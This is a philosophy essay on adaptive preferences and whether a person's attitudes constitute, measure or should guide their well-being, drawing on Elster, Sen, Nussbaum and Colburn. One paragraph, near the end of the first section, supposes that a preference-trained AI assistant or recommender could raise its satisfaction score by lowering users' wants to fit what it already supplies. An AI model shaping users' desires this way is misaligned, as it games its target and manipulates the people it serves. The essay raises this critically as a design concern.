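# Adaptive Preferences and the Case Against Letting Attitudes Define Benefit

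## The claim under attack: that a person's attitudes settle what is good for them

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person has at least partly because the alternatives are unavailable, or because the person believes they are. The standard example is Aesop's *The Fox and the Grapes*, in which a fox repeatedly fails to reach a bunch of grapes and walks off saying that they are surely sour. Since the early 1980s, several writers, including the social theorist Jon Elster, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, have used similar cases involving poor and oppressed people to argue against the popular view that what is good for a person depends entirely on what that person wants or approves of.

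Has the fox lost anything? He has no grapes, but by the end he does not want any. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, pointed out that a utilitarian who counts well-being in satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from this fox, since he thinks them sour anyway. Yet the fox thinks them sour because he is convinced that he will not get them, and so his low opinion of the grapes can hardly justify keeping them from him. (Strictly, Aesop's fox changes his belief about how the grapes taste. Elster separates that from a change in what one wants, and the argument against the popular view needs the change in wants.)

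### Subjectivism and its rival

The dispute is about benefit, or well-being, which is what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or good for somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but leaves open whether it was good for the giver. Philosophers also set aside what is good merely as a means, and ask what is good for a person in itself. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls.

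Subjectivism holds that something benefits a person only because, and to the extent that, the person has a favourable attitude toward it, such as a desire, a preference, approval or a feeling of satisfaction. This definition combines two ideas that Sen and Williams (1982) distinguish in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the collection that contains Elster's paper. The first is that nothing counts unless somebody desires it, and the second is that the strength of the desire determines how much a thing counts. Sen and Williams were writing about moral importance, but the distinction also applies to benefit. If we accept only the first idea, a thing may count for a great deal while the desire for it is tiny, then for nothing once the desire is gone. Subjectivism as defined here avoids this jump because the benefit shrinks as the desire weakens.

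Suppose Ruth cannot read, and her town council is considering a free evening class for adults. Suppose also that she might care about reading for its own sake, apart from its use in shops and offices. A subjectivist holds that learning to read would be good for Ruth if, and to the extent that, she has some favourable attitude toward it.

The desire-satisfaction theory is the best-known form of subjectivism, and it singles out one attitude. Ruth benefits when something she desires comes about, and most of its defenders add that a stronger desire means a greater benefit. "Satisfaction" here does not mean a feeling. In the standard version, as Heathwood explains, the desired thing only has to happen. If Ruth also wants her sister abroad to learn to read, and the sister does, then Ruth is better off before any letter arrives. (Some desire theorists find this hard to believe and count only satisfactions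 that the person knows about.)

On an objective theory, by contrast, some things benefit a person whether or not the person wants them. If knowledge is one of them, Ruth would be better off for learning to read even if she never saw the point of it.

The two sides mostly agree about what is good for people. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, and Heathwood notes that a desire theorist can use this to explain why such things look like objective goods. They disagree about which explains the other, the desire or the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Aristotle in holding that we want to write a great novel because we think doing so is good, and that we don't think it good because it would satisfy a desire. A desire theorist replies that the desire comes first. Cases in which people want what is good for them can't settle this, so philosophers have invented many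 in which what someone wants differs from what seems good for them, such as John Rawls's gifted person whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass. Adaptive preferences attract so much attention partly because they look like real cases of this kind.

### Railton's thought

The main attraction of subjectivism is the idea, stated by the philosopher Peter Railton in 1986, that what is valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Denying this, he wrote, would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the idea with Ann, whose job is tedious and feels meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Someone who insisted that these things were good for Ann all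 the same would be describing a good that has nothing to do with her. Desiring something is an obvious way of finding it attractive, so, as Heathwood says, the idea suggests a link between well-being and desire.

How much Railton's thought supports is less clear, because it states only a necessary condition. It rules out benefits that would leave a person cold, but does not imply that whatever attracts a person is good for them. It is also vague about the connection between a person and what is good for them. On a strict reading, which Fanciullo takes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, a thing is good for someone only if that person values that very thing. Fanciullo objects that infants and cats do not value anything in this sense, though things can plainly go well or badly for them, and that a person might place no value on friendship while getting a great deal of joy and affection from friends.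 He proposes the weaker condition that a thing is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling for them. People who believe in an objective list of goods can accept this condition if the goods on their list involve such feeling.

The two interpretations differ on Ruth's case. If she is indifferent to reading, the strict interpretation implies that it cannot currently be good for her. On Fanciullo's interpretation, it could be good for her, so long as it would give her some pleasure or interest once she could do it. His interpretation also fits Ann's example better. Her case is persuasive because she gets nothing out of her job while she has it, and a person who has never had the thing in question may not be in her position.

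### The argument from adaptive preferences

Now give Ruth a history. As a girl she wanted to go to school. Her family kept her at home, and everybody around her took it for granted that girls like her had no use for books. Over the years the wish wore away. She now says that she has no interest in reading, and she is sincere. The argument against subjectivism generalises from people like her:

1. Something benefits a person only because, and to the extent that, she has a favourable attitude toward it.
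2. A deprived person's attitudes can sink to fit her deprivation, until she no longer wants what she cannot have and is content with what she has.
3. So, if premise 1 is true, a deprived person whose attitudes have sunk this far lacks nothing that would benefit her.
4. But she does lack something that would benefit her.
5. So premise 1 is false.

The argument is against the part of subjectivism that Railton's thought supports, the claim that there is no benefit where there is no favourable attitude. Much therefore depends on premise 4. An objective theorist may not defend it by saying that reading is good for everybody, because that would assume that premise 1 is false. It has to rest on a judgement that people make about the case before they have a theory. Sen and Williams appeal to such a judgement when they write that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or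 experience to desire freedom, and that freedom may be valuable even so. Heathwood, who has defended the desire theory against many other objections, concedes that the life of someone who has adapted "seems like an unfortunate situation" and that the theory may be unable to account for this. So premise 4 has some appeal for both subjectivists and objective theorists, though this doesn't show that it is true.

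Subjectivists have replied by rejecting different steps of the argument. Some revise premise 1 so that only corrected attitudes count, such as those Ruth would have with full information. Her present indifference then no longer shows that reading would do nothing for her, so step 3 does not follow. Others keep premise 1 and count people's actual attitudes. They can question step 3, because Ruth may have lost one desire while her illiteracy still frustrates many others. If it frustrates none, they deny premise 4. Another reply also denies premise 4, on the ground that a preference's origin doesn't affect whether satisfying it is good for the person who has it. On this reply, people who feel that Ruth is missing something are reacting to her childhood.

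Premise 2 is open to a different kind of doubt because it is a factual claim about deprived people, who may be less content than it requires. Premise 1 also does not specify when the person must have the attitude, so a subjectivist who gives weight to what Ruth wanted as a girl, and not only to what she wants as a woman, can resist step 3 and agree that she lacks something.

### Constituting, measuring and guiding

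Writers on adaptive preferences attack different claims. The argument above is against the claim that attitudes constitute benefit, meaning that being better off consists in getting what one has a favourable attitude toward. A more modest claim is that attitudes measure benefit, meaning that what people want or say they are satisfied with is good evidence of benefit, whatever benefit is. A third claim, about policy, is that attitudes should guide what governments and other agents do for people.

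Economists have moved between these claims. According to Heathwood, the early welfare economist A.C. Pigou thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and turned to desires because he needed a way to measure those states with money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and equated well-being with preference satisfaction. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

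The philosopher Daniel Hausman has returned to the modest claim that preferences may be evidence of what is good for a person. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject identifying welfare with preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions under which Hausman thinks choices are evidence of what is good for the chooser: she has true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible, is a competent judge of what promotes her own well-being, and is aiming at her own well-being when she chooses. Ruth may meet the first and third conditions, since she knew that school was closed to her and may be looking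 after her own interests as she sees them. But her competence to judge this one matter is in doubt, because her judgement is what adapted.

That doubt makes sense only if one has already given up the simplest subjectivism. If Ruth's actual desires constitute her benefit, they cannot mislead anyone about it, though her words or choices might misrepresent her desires. So an attack on attitudes as a measure of benefit needs something like premise 4 as much as the attack on subjectivism does.

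Hausman wants policy-makers to manage without a theory of well-being and to rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch also worries that these platitudes justify using other evidence just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction and objective statistics such as literacy rates, and that Hausman's account gives policy-makers no way to decide which to trust when these disagree. For example, life satisfaction surveys and literacy rates would disagree sharply for a population of contented people who cannot read.

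What the council should do about Ruth is a separate question. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that the best reason for policy to respond to preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people, and that where they are not, there is little reason to satisfy them. That conclusion seems hasty. Hersch mentions another possible reason, that an elected government ought to enact the will of the people, and this reason would hold even if the people's will were poor evidence of their good. An objective theory of well-being also doesn't entitle anyone to force Ruth to attend the evening class. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can consistently hold a highly élitist view of well-being and forbid all paternalism, that is, interference with people for their own good.

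Elster's opening question belongs to this last group. He asked why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice and social choice when the process that shapes the wants may pre-empt the choice. Sen's complaint, as Ingrid Robeyns presents it in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, is mainly about using happiness and desire to measure well-being. Heathwood treats adaptation as a possible counterexample to the desire theory itself. A reply to one of these objections may not answer the other two.

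The same claims bear on AI systems built to satisfy users' preferences or win their approval. Developers commonly train AI assistants on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and companies tune recommendation systems to clicks, viewing time and ratings. A designer who defends such a target by saying it benefits users assumes that their attitudes constitute their benefit, or at least measure it. But the vine did nothing to the fox, whereas an assistant that someone talks to every day may change what that person wants, even if nobody intended it to. Heathwood raises a similar problem about advertising when he asks whether people really benefit from getting a silly gadget that subliminal advertising has brainwashed them into wanting. A system that scores well when its users are satisfied can raise its score by giving them more of what they want or by lowering their wants to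 match what it already supplies. If attitudes constitute benefit, it is hard to explain why lowering users' wants leaves them worse off, and if they do not, the designer needs some other account of what the system is for.

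## Elster: wants shaped by what is available

Elster's point about the fox, that indifference caused by exclusion cannot justify the exclusion, also applies to Ruth's council. If the council cancelled the evening class because women who never went to school show no interest in it, it would be using an effect of their exclusion as a reason to keep excluding them.

The argument can't rest on causation alone. A man who moves to the coast for work and finds he loves sailing also owes his new want to what was available, and nobody would discount it. Elster therefore spent much of his chapter in Sen and Williams' collection separating adaptation from other ways wants change. He did the same in a slightly different version of the chapter in his 1983 book, also called *Sour grapes*.

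### Two complaints against utilitarianism

In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton summarises Elster's objections to the utilitarian instruction to satisfy people's wants. If wants adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the instruction doesn't help us choose what to do. Satisfying an adapted want also seems not good enough. The fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he managed without them.

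In Elster's own version, each complaint applies to a different kind of utilitarian. An ordinal utilitarian knows only how people rank the options. Suppose Ruth prefers her life without reading for as long as she can't read, but would come to prefer a life with reading if she learned. She would then prefer whichever life she had, and the ordinal utilitarian would have no further basis for choosing between them. This problem arises whenever each of two situations leads people to prefer it, even if there are limits to how far wants adapt. A cardinal utilitarian, who measures amounts of satisfaction and adds them up, can compare the totals. But a unit of satisfaction that comes from resignation counts as much as any other, so the cardinal utilitarian may recommend the arrangement under which people have learned to want least.

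### What adaptation is not

Sen had discussed farm workers who are reluctant to move to the city even though wages are higher there, and who might come to like it if they went. Elster asks why a worker's taste would change. If he learned what city life is like, sending him back to the farm would not by itself restore his old preference, but if he merely got used to the city, he would get used to the farm again. Elster treats irreversibility as a useful sign of learning and not as its definition, because an addict's new preference may also be irreversible. Utilitarians can deal with learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives, and a government could help people to experiment, though Elster worries that someone reared every second year in the countryside would choose with more information but have less substance as a person. Utilitarians can't deal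 in the same way with preferences that simply change with where the worker lives.

In precommitment, the want comes before the restriction. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others avoid marriage to be sure that they don't love each other merely for lack of alternatives. The two processes can also occur together, when someone closes off alternatives because of a want that later survives only because they are closed. The order also matters in politics. The historian Paul Veyne described how subjects in classical antiquity came to glorify their rulers, and Elster comments that oppressed people may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression without having invented the oppression.

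Those rulers benefited from having contented subjects, but Elster denies that manipulation explains sour grapes. He thinks people find it hard to live with wanting what they can't have, and their wants shrink because this relieves them, whether or not it also suits somebody else. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that "the supreme exercise of power" is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that this kind of manipulation violates autonomy, and condemns it outright. But he doubts that rulers can even bring about such attitudes by trying to, which seems too strong a claim in a world with advertising. An AI system that changed its users' wants without anybody intending it would fall somewhere between manipulation and sour grapes.

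Elster uses a missed promotion to distinguish adaptation from wishful thinking. A man who tells himself that his superiors fear his ability has misread the situation. If he decides instead that the top job was never worth having, he may have the facts right but now values the job less. He could also notice that he is frustrated and set about enjoying the free time his humbler job allows.

That last response is character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes their desires to fit what they can have. Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended it. The planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Adaptation, by contrast, works through what Elster calls a drive, which relieves the tension without the person deciding anything. Elster thinks planning can leave people more satisfied without reducing their autonomy. He also thinks a sensible planner keeps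 a few wants beyond their means, because people need something to look forward to in order to be happy. By 1983 he had become more cautious, and wrote in the book's preface that there is "hubris" in the view that one can be master of one's soul.

### Signs and tests

Adaptation and planning can both end with someone wanting only what they can get, so Elster looks for differences in how they get there. Adaptation happens without the person's awareness. It tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their situation requires, whereas a planner can in principle stop at the right point. It usually works by downgrading what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to upgrade what is within it. A man in an imperfect marriage may adapt by dwelling on the faults of the women who rejected him, or plan by cultivating the good points of the woman who accepted him. An adapted preference also tends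 to reverse when the options do. Elster offers most of these differences as tendencies, and says that in general we can tell adaptation from planning only by looking at how the want was formed.

Since outsiders rarely can do that, he proposes some indirect tests. One comes from his reply to Isaiah Berlin, who had objected that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a person could become freer just by wanting less. Elster argues that if I want to do something, am free to do it, and know that I am also free not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped my want. Some disreputable process may still have produced it, but not adaptation. He adds that someone who wants many things that are out of reach probably does not adapt much in general, so frustration is some evidence of autonomy.

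The freedom test works less well for long-held wants. Suppose the council opens its class and Ruth knows she may attend, but she still prefers to spend her evenings at home. She passes the test because she is now free to do either. Yet her indifference formed when she was not free, and being allowed to attend does not restore the curiosity she had as a girl. Elster could answer that adaptation is reversible, so an indifference that outlasts its cause is not adaptive. But that would exclude people whose wants never recover, who are among the most troubling cases for subjectivism. Asking whether she was free when the want formed would better fit the end of his chapter, where he argues that ethics needs history and cites Aristotle's point that blame may depend on whether a person had a choice at some earlier time.

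Elster's other test, which he puts forward "quite tentatively", compares a person's strict preferences, P₁ and P₂, under two feasible sets, meaning two sets of options the person can actually obtain. For the preferences to count as autonomous, there must be no pair of options x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A strict preference may become indifference, or indifference a strict preference, but a strict preference may not reverse. His example is a man who, while free, would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being a free civilian second and being a prisoner last. He fails the test because he now prefers being a guard to both of the options he used to rank above it. If the camp had only made him indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, with both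 still above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-mastery.

This also creates a difficulty for Ruth's case. She used to prefer reading to not reading and now doesn't care either way, so her preference has faded rather than reversed. The condition picks out people who have come to love their situation, but it can miss people like Ruth who have only stopped minding it.

### Discontent in the Industrial Revolution

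Elster's main example is the historians' debate over whether industrialisation made British people better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. He asks what a utilitarian should say if industrialisation gave people more but raised their wants faster than it satisfied them. Let x be Britain before industrialisation, y the industrial Britain that came about, and z an industrial Britain whose benefits reached more people or were greater for everyone. Elster assumes that x scores highest by pre-industrial wants, while by industrial wants z scores highest and x lowest. He also assumes that people got more satisfaction from x with their old wants than from y with their new ones.

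He states these assumptions only as inequalities, so the table illustrates them with invented numbers that satisfy them all.

| Society | Total satisfaction with pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction with industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| x: before industrialisation | 10 | 3 |
| y: industrialisation as it happened | 8 | 6 |
| z: industrialisation with greater benefits | 7 | 12 |

People who live through the change go from 10 to 6. They would not go back, because with their new wants the old life would give them only 3. The two columns rank x and y in opposite orders, so an ordinal utilitarian can make no recommendation. A cardinal utilitarian compares 10 with 6 and recommends staying in x. Elster finds this unacceptable, because it implies that even the smallest loss of welfare outweighs any gain in autonomy. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought the old rural life was cosy and romantic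 but "not worthy of human beings".

The top row shows adaptation in the other direction. People with industrial wants score 3 in x. If their wants fall to match x, they score 10, although nobody has gained any food, pay or schooling. The cardinal utilitarian has to count that as an improvement of 7, while moving the same people from x to y with their wants unchanged would add only 3. Elster says we don't want to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers, nor do we want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting.

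Elster concedes that industrialisation lowers welfare in his example, but he holds that it also raises autonomy and that the gain outweighs the loss. A subjectivist about benefit can agree, provided that autonomy matters for some reason other than being good for the person who has it. The example counts against subjectivism only if autonomy benefits people whether or not they want it, or if satisfying an adapted want does them less good than the welfare totals suggest. Holton's remark that the fox would have done better with the grapes goes further in this direction than Elster's example does.

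The example has difficulties too, one of which Elster admits himself. People in the Industrial Revolution may have been discontented because they had absurdly high hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could set aside frustration that rests on a false belief. He had discussed a similar puzzle from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US military that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton blamed excessive hopes, while Elster suggests that better chances may have freed soldiers from adapted wants. To the objection about the Industrial Revolution, he replies that a moral theory shouldn't depend on such facts, and that even a realistic, modest chance of improvement may make people acutely dissatisfied. He isn't fully confident in either reply, and says that this leaves "a gap in my argument".

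The political theorist Brian Barry reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1983 and thought Elster had gone much too fast. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose rankings we are comparing. A man in 1850 might say he would find his counterpart's life in 1750 pretty tough, but that it would probably have been all right had he grown up in it. Barry also noticed that Elster seems to measure satisfaction by the absence of unsatisfied wants. If we count satisfied wants instead, people who want more may be more satisfied despite their frustrations, and the fall from 10 to 6 may disappear. Elster is entitled to stipulate the fall, since he needs only one possible case to make his point, but the stipulation depends on how we compare rankings and measure satisfaction.

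Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objected that most of the table requires too much of the people in it. Villagers in 1750 could not score y and z without a premonition of factory life. A plain utilitarian needs only the 10 and the 6, which measure how people fare in their own society with the wants they have there. Mongin also pointed out that Elster's signs of autonomy conflict here. Industrial people long for z, which they can't have, and this suggests they are no longer adapting. But they have also reversed the old ranking of x and y, which the no-reversal condition forbids. Elster relied on the longing for z and expected the no-reversal condition to have few applications. That seems the right choice, because we should expect a reversal when adapted people stop adapting. A reversal can show that the feasible set has affected someone's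 wants, but not which of the two rankings is the adapted one.

### The missing account of autonomy

Elster's case depends on autonomy, but in the 1982 chapter he writes that he cannot define autonomous wants. In the book, he treats autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever remains after removing the wants that formed in one of the bad ways. In *The Market and the Forum*, he later compares it to good judgement, since we can recognise people who weigh evidence well without being able to define how they do it. He similarly describes autonomous preferences as those that no irrelevant causal process has shaped. He calls this "a singularly unhelpful explanation" and lists irrelevant processes, including adaptation, conformity and the obsession with novelty.

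Barry asked why it should be irrational, rather than simply lucky, to gain a taste for what we can get and lose it for what we can't. Most of us do this, and Elster accepts that all wants have causes. The fox may be irrational because he deludes himself about the grapes, but Barry saw no such self-delusion in the ordinary person of 1850, who cared more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people had in 1750. Nussbaum similarly objects that giving up an impossible ambition is sometimes healthy.

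The philosopher Ben Colburn offers the most developed repair. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster's reasoning is circular, since adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, and autonomy is what we have when we remove processes like adaptation. He also argues that Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning in three ways, none of which works. First, Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal" process, but planning has causes too. Second, Elster says adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, which doesn't undermine autonomy. Third, Elster says drives shape adapted preferences while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but whose upbringing has given her a strong desire to have only obedient desires. If that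 higher-order desire suppresses her reluctance without her noticing, she hasn't planned her character in any admirable sense.

Colburn starts instead with a positive definition, on which people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. People decide for themselves only if they would endorse their values on reflection and that reflection would be independent. Covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert if it can explain what someone wants only while it stays hidden from them. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting it or disown the desire, but the frames can no longer fully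 explain a desire they sincerely hold. Likewise, the fox says he leaves the grapes because they are sour, but he couldn't go on believing this if he realised that his only ground for it was that he can't reach them.

This avoids the circularity, because Colburn can define autonomy without referring to adaptation. It also handles hunger, which can persist even when we know its cause, and it separates adaptation from planning, since planners know what they are doing. Colburn acknowledges that the repair will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently or doesn't think it important, and he does not claim that freedom from covert influence is all that independence requires.

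Colburn's treatment of the fox is less secure than it looks, however, because it depends on the fox's belief about the taste, and wants can change without depending on any belief that the truth would undermine. Ruth might say, "I stopped caring about books because nobody would let me near them," and still not care. She would know the true explanation, so by Colburn's definition nothing covert is now at work. He could reply that the process was hidden while it was going on, or that an indifference she understands and accepts has become her own. The first reply makes her history decisive even though she now understands it. The second implies that a deprived person can make her resignation autonomous just by seeing where it came from, which would favor whoever deprived her.

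Even where the influence was covert, Colburn has explained only what is wrong with how the want arose. The cinema audience did not decide for themselves to want ice cream, but they may enjoy it as much as anyone, and Colburn would need another argument to show that it does them less good. Dale Dorsey goes further and denies that autonomy can explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences.

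## Sen and Nussbaum: deprived people who do not complain

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but many deprived people have never wanted what they lack, because nobody around them had it or because they grew up hearing that it was not for people like them. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum observes that Elster's account leaves such people out, while Sen's focuses on them. She and Sen wrote mostly about poor women in India and used these cases to argue about what benefit is, whereas Elster had relied on the value of autonomy.

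### Sen's argument

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, pointed out that people who see no hope of change, or who accept the established order as legitimate, have good reason to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this saves them from serious disappointment and helps them get by. But anyone who measures benefit by happiness or satisfied desire will record them as doing fairly well, and may send help to people who have suffered less and complained more. This is unfair to the deprived, because the way they survive counts against them. Sen insisted that an underfed or overworked person is deeply deprived "no matter what the utility metrics say".

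Defining benefit by a different attitude doesn't avoid the problem. In her LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns quotes an earlier remark by Sen that our sense of what is possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A survey of people's feelings may therefore miss the same deprivation as a count of their satisfied desires.

Sen was also answering writers who doubted that personal welfare was a workable idea in some traditional societies. They had observed that a typical woman in rural India, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by saying how her family was doing. Sen took the observation seriously but rejected the conclusion. He wrote that acute inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". Where a household gives its women less food and medical care, a woman who thinks only of the family helps keep that inequality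 going.

Sen explained inequality within households by treating the household as a bargain. A husband and wife may both do better together than apart, but they could share the work, food and money in many ways, and what is better for one is often worse for the other. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, the outcome depends partly on how each would fare if cooperation broke down. Sen added two other influences. Other things being equal, a wife gets a worse deal if her idea of her own interest gives little weight to her own well-being, or if the family thinks she contributes little, however many hours she works. A worse deal now also leads to a worse deal later, because a woman with less schooling and fewer chances to earn has a weaker bargaining position. Sen therefore holds that women's attitudes strongly affect how well they live, but denies that those attitudes are the measure of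 how well they live.

Sen's own measure uses functionings and capabilities. Functionings are things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in community life. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be one of these things. If the council announced that everyone was welcome at its evening class, Ruth would have the capability to read only if she could also get there and had the evening free.

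Capabilities are too varied to add up directly, so somebody has to judge how much each one matters. Sen thinks capabilities have value even for people who have never considered that question. He would include the capability to be happy among them, but would not use happiness to measure them all.

### The widows of Singur

Sen's most striking evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, at Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Many widows and widowers rated their own health in the survey. As Nussbaum reports Sen's figures, 45.6% of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective answer. (The 45.6%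 may cover only the widowers who said "indifferent", in which case the gap was wider.) Yet widows in India tend to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

The figures show that widows and widowers described themselves very differently, but they do not show that the widows alone were responsible for the difference. Nussbaum mentions that privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone. Some of the gap may therefore come from widowers who complained more than their health warranted.

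Age may also explain some of the difference. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports more recent figures showing that about 55% of women aged sixty and above are widows and about 15% of men that age are widowers, partly because husbands are typically six years older than their wives. Women are therefore likely to be widowed younger than men, and Singur's widows may have been younger than its widowers. But age could hardly explain why none of the widows called her health indifferent.

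The survey also asked about health, not wants. A widow who says she is well may have a false belief about her health, or a low standard for being well, and may still want to be healthy. If so, her desire is unsatisfied without her knowing it, and a desire-satisfaction theorist can say she is worse off for it. The Singur figures are therefore evidence against using people's own reports to measure benefit, but much weaker evidence against the view that attitudes constitute it.

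The same is true of a larger comparison that Sen published in 2002, which Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, describe. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives of any Indian state, but its people also reported by far the most illness. Bihar, where schools and medical services were woeful, reported among the least. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Sen's explanation was that people with little education or medical care are less able to recognise an illness as a treatable condition, and may take it for a natural state. (When Srinivasan and colleagues compared individuals instead of states, they found that poorer Indians report more illness, not less.)

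Sen also found evidence of women's deprivation in their lower survival, which did not depend on what they said about their lives. Women tend to live longer than men where both get similar food and care. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only about 93 in India, where the ratio had been falling since 1901. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's.

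### Jayamma, Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum describes particular women and how their attitudes changed, which can't be learned from the survey figures. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She didn't complain, because she knew this was how things were and would be. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children with her wages, and she also did all the housework. This didn't strike her as wrong either, and she "didn't waste time yearning for another way". But Nussbaum also calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity, so she was not submissive about everything.

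Vasanti, by contrast, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, and she wanted it to stop, but she also thought women had to put up with such things once they had left their own families for a husband's home. She was terrified about how she would survive if she left him. She eventually left, and a loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, helped her change her life. She now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases and goading the police to act.

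Nussbaum also talked with a group of severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their physical situation. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also protected their food from flies and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked about the biggest change the programme had brought, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now."

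The women of Andhra Pradesh started to protest before they were in decent health. A government that judged the programme by their satisfaction at that point might have concluded that it had made them worse off. Elster raised the same problem about the Industrial Revolution, but here it arises in a village, among women who could compare their lives before and after.

Nussbaum distinguishes two stages in what these women learned. A woman first comes to see that her situation is bad, and then comes to see herself as a citizen with a right to a better one. Vasanti had always known that the violence was bad for her, so she only had to go through the second stage. Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh had to go through both.

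Only the first stage bears directly on subjectivism. The second is about justice, and a subjectivist about benefit can agree that a woman has rights she has never heard of. Vasanti is not much of a counterexample, because she wanted the violence to stop all along, and a subjectivist can easily explain why stopping it would benefit her. The women of Andhra Pradesh are a harder case, although they held false beliefs about their own health, which some subjectivists would correct before asking what the women wanted. Jayamma is harder still. She seems to have known how the kiln treated women and not to have minded. (The philosopher H. E. Baber, who has reread these cases, doubts that such women lack the wants in question.)

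### Wings, opera and clean water

These cases are broader than Elster's because they include lifelong habituation. Suppose Ruth has a neighbour, Miriam, who never wanted to go to school. We cannot use Elster's no-reversal condition to fault Miriam's indifference, because she has no earlier preference to compare it with. A subjectivist might explain Ruth's loss by pointing to what she wanted as a girl, but any loss to Miriam would need a different explanation.

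Elster also set manipulation aside, which is hard to do with Miriam because other people taught her what to want. Nussbaum draws here on John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill argued that men wanted women's willing affection as well as their obedience, and so "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". A girl educated this way may find some options closed to her and also hear from everyone she trusts that she shouldn't want them.

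In another respect the cases are narrower than Elster's, since they all concern a few basic goods such as health, education and safety from violence. Nussbaum thinks this restriction is essential. Many children want to fly like birds and later drop the idea. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Someone who grows to only five feet four usually gives up on becoming a basketball star. Each of them found that what they wanted was out of reach and stopped wanting it, without planning to and without being free to do otherwise. By Elster's criteria they have adapted just as the fox did, and they are probably better off for it.

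Nussbaum concludes that whether an adaptation is bad depends on what the person has stopped wanting. We need a theory of which goods are central, meaning goods that people have a right to, before we can distinguish Jayamma's case from the disappointed opera singer's. For the same reason, Nussbaum rejects Elster's suggestion that someone who wants many unattainable things is probably more autonomous. She cares whether people want what they have a right to. Vasanti was a little freer than Jayamma because she hated the abuse, but also longing to fly would not have made her freer.

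Elster can reply that planning is a better way to give up impossible wants. But most people don't give up on opera by planning, and they don't seem to have lost anything important by letting the wish fade. So Nussbaum's objection shows at least that we can't tell from how a want disappeared whether the person is worse off without it.

The philosopher Serene Khader combines the two approaches in a definition that Robeyns quotes in her LibreTexts chapter. For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in good ones. Giving up on opera does not meet the first condition, because a person can flourish without it.

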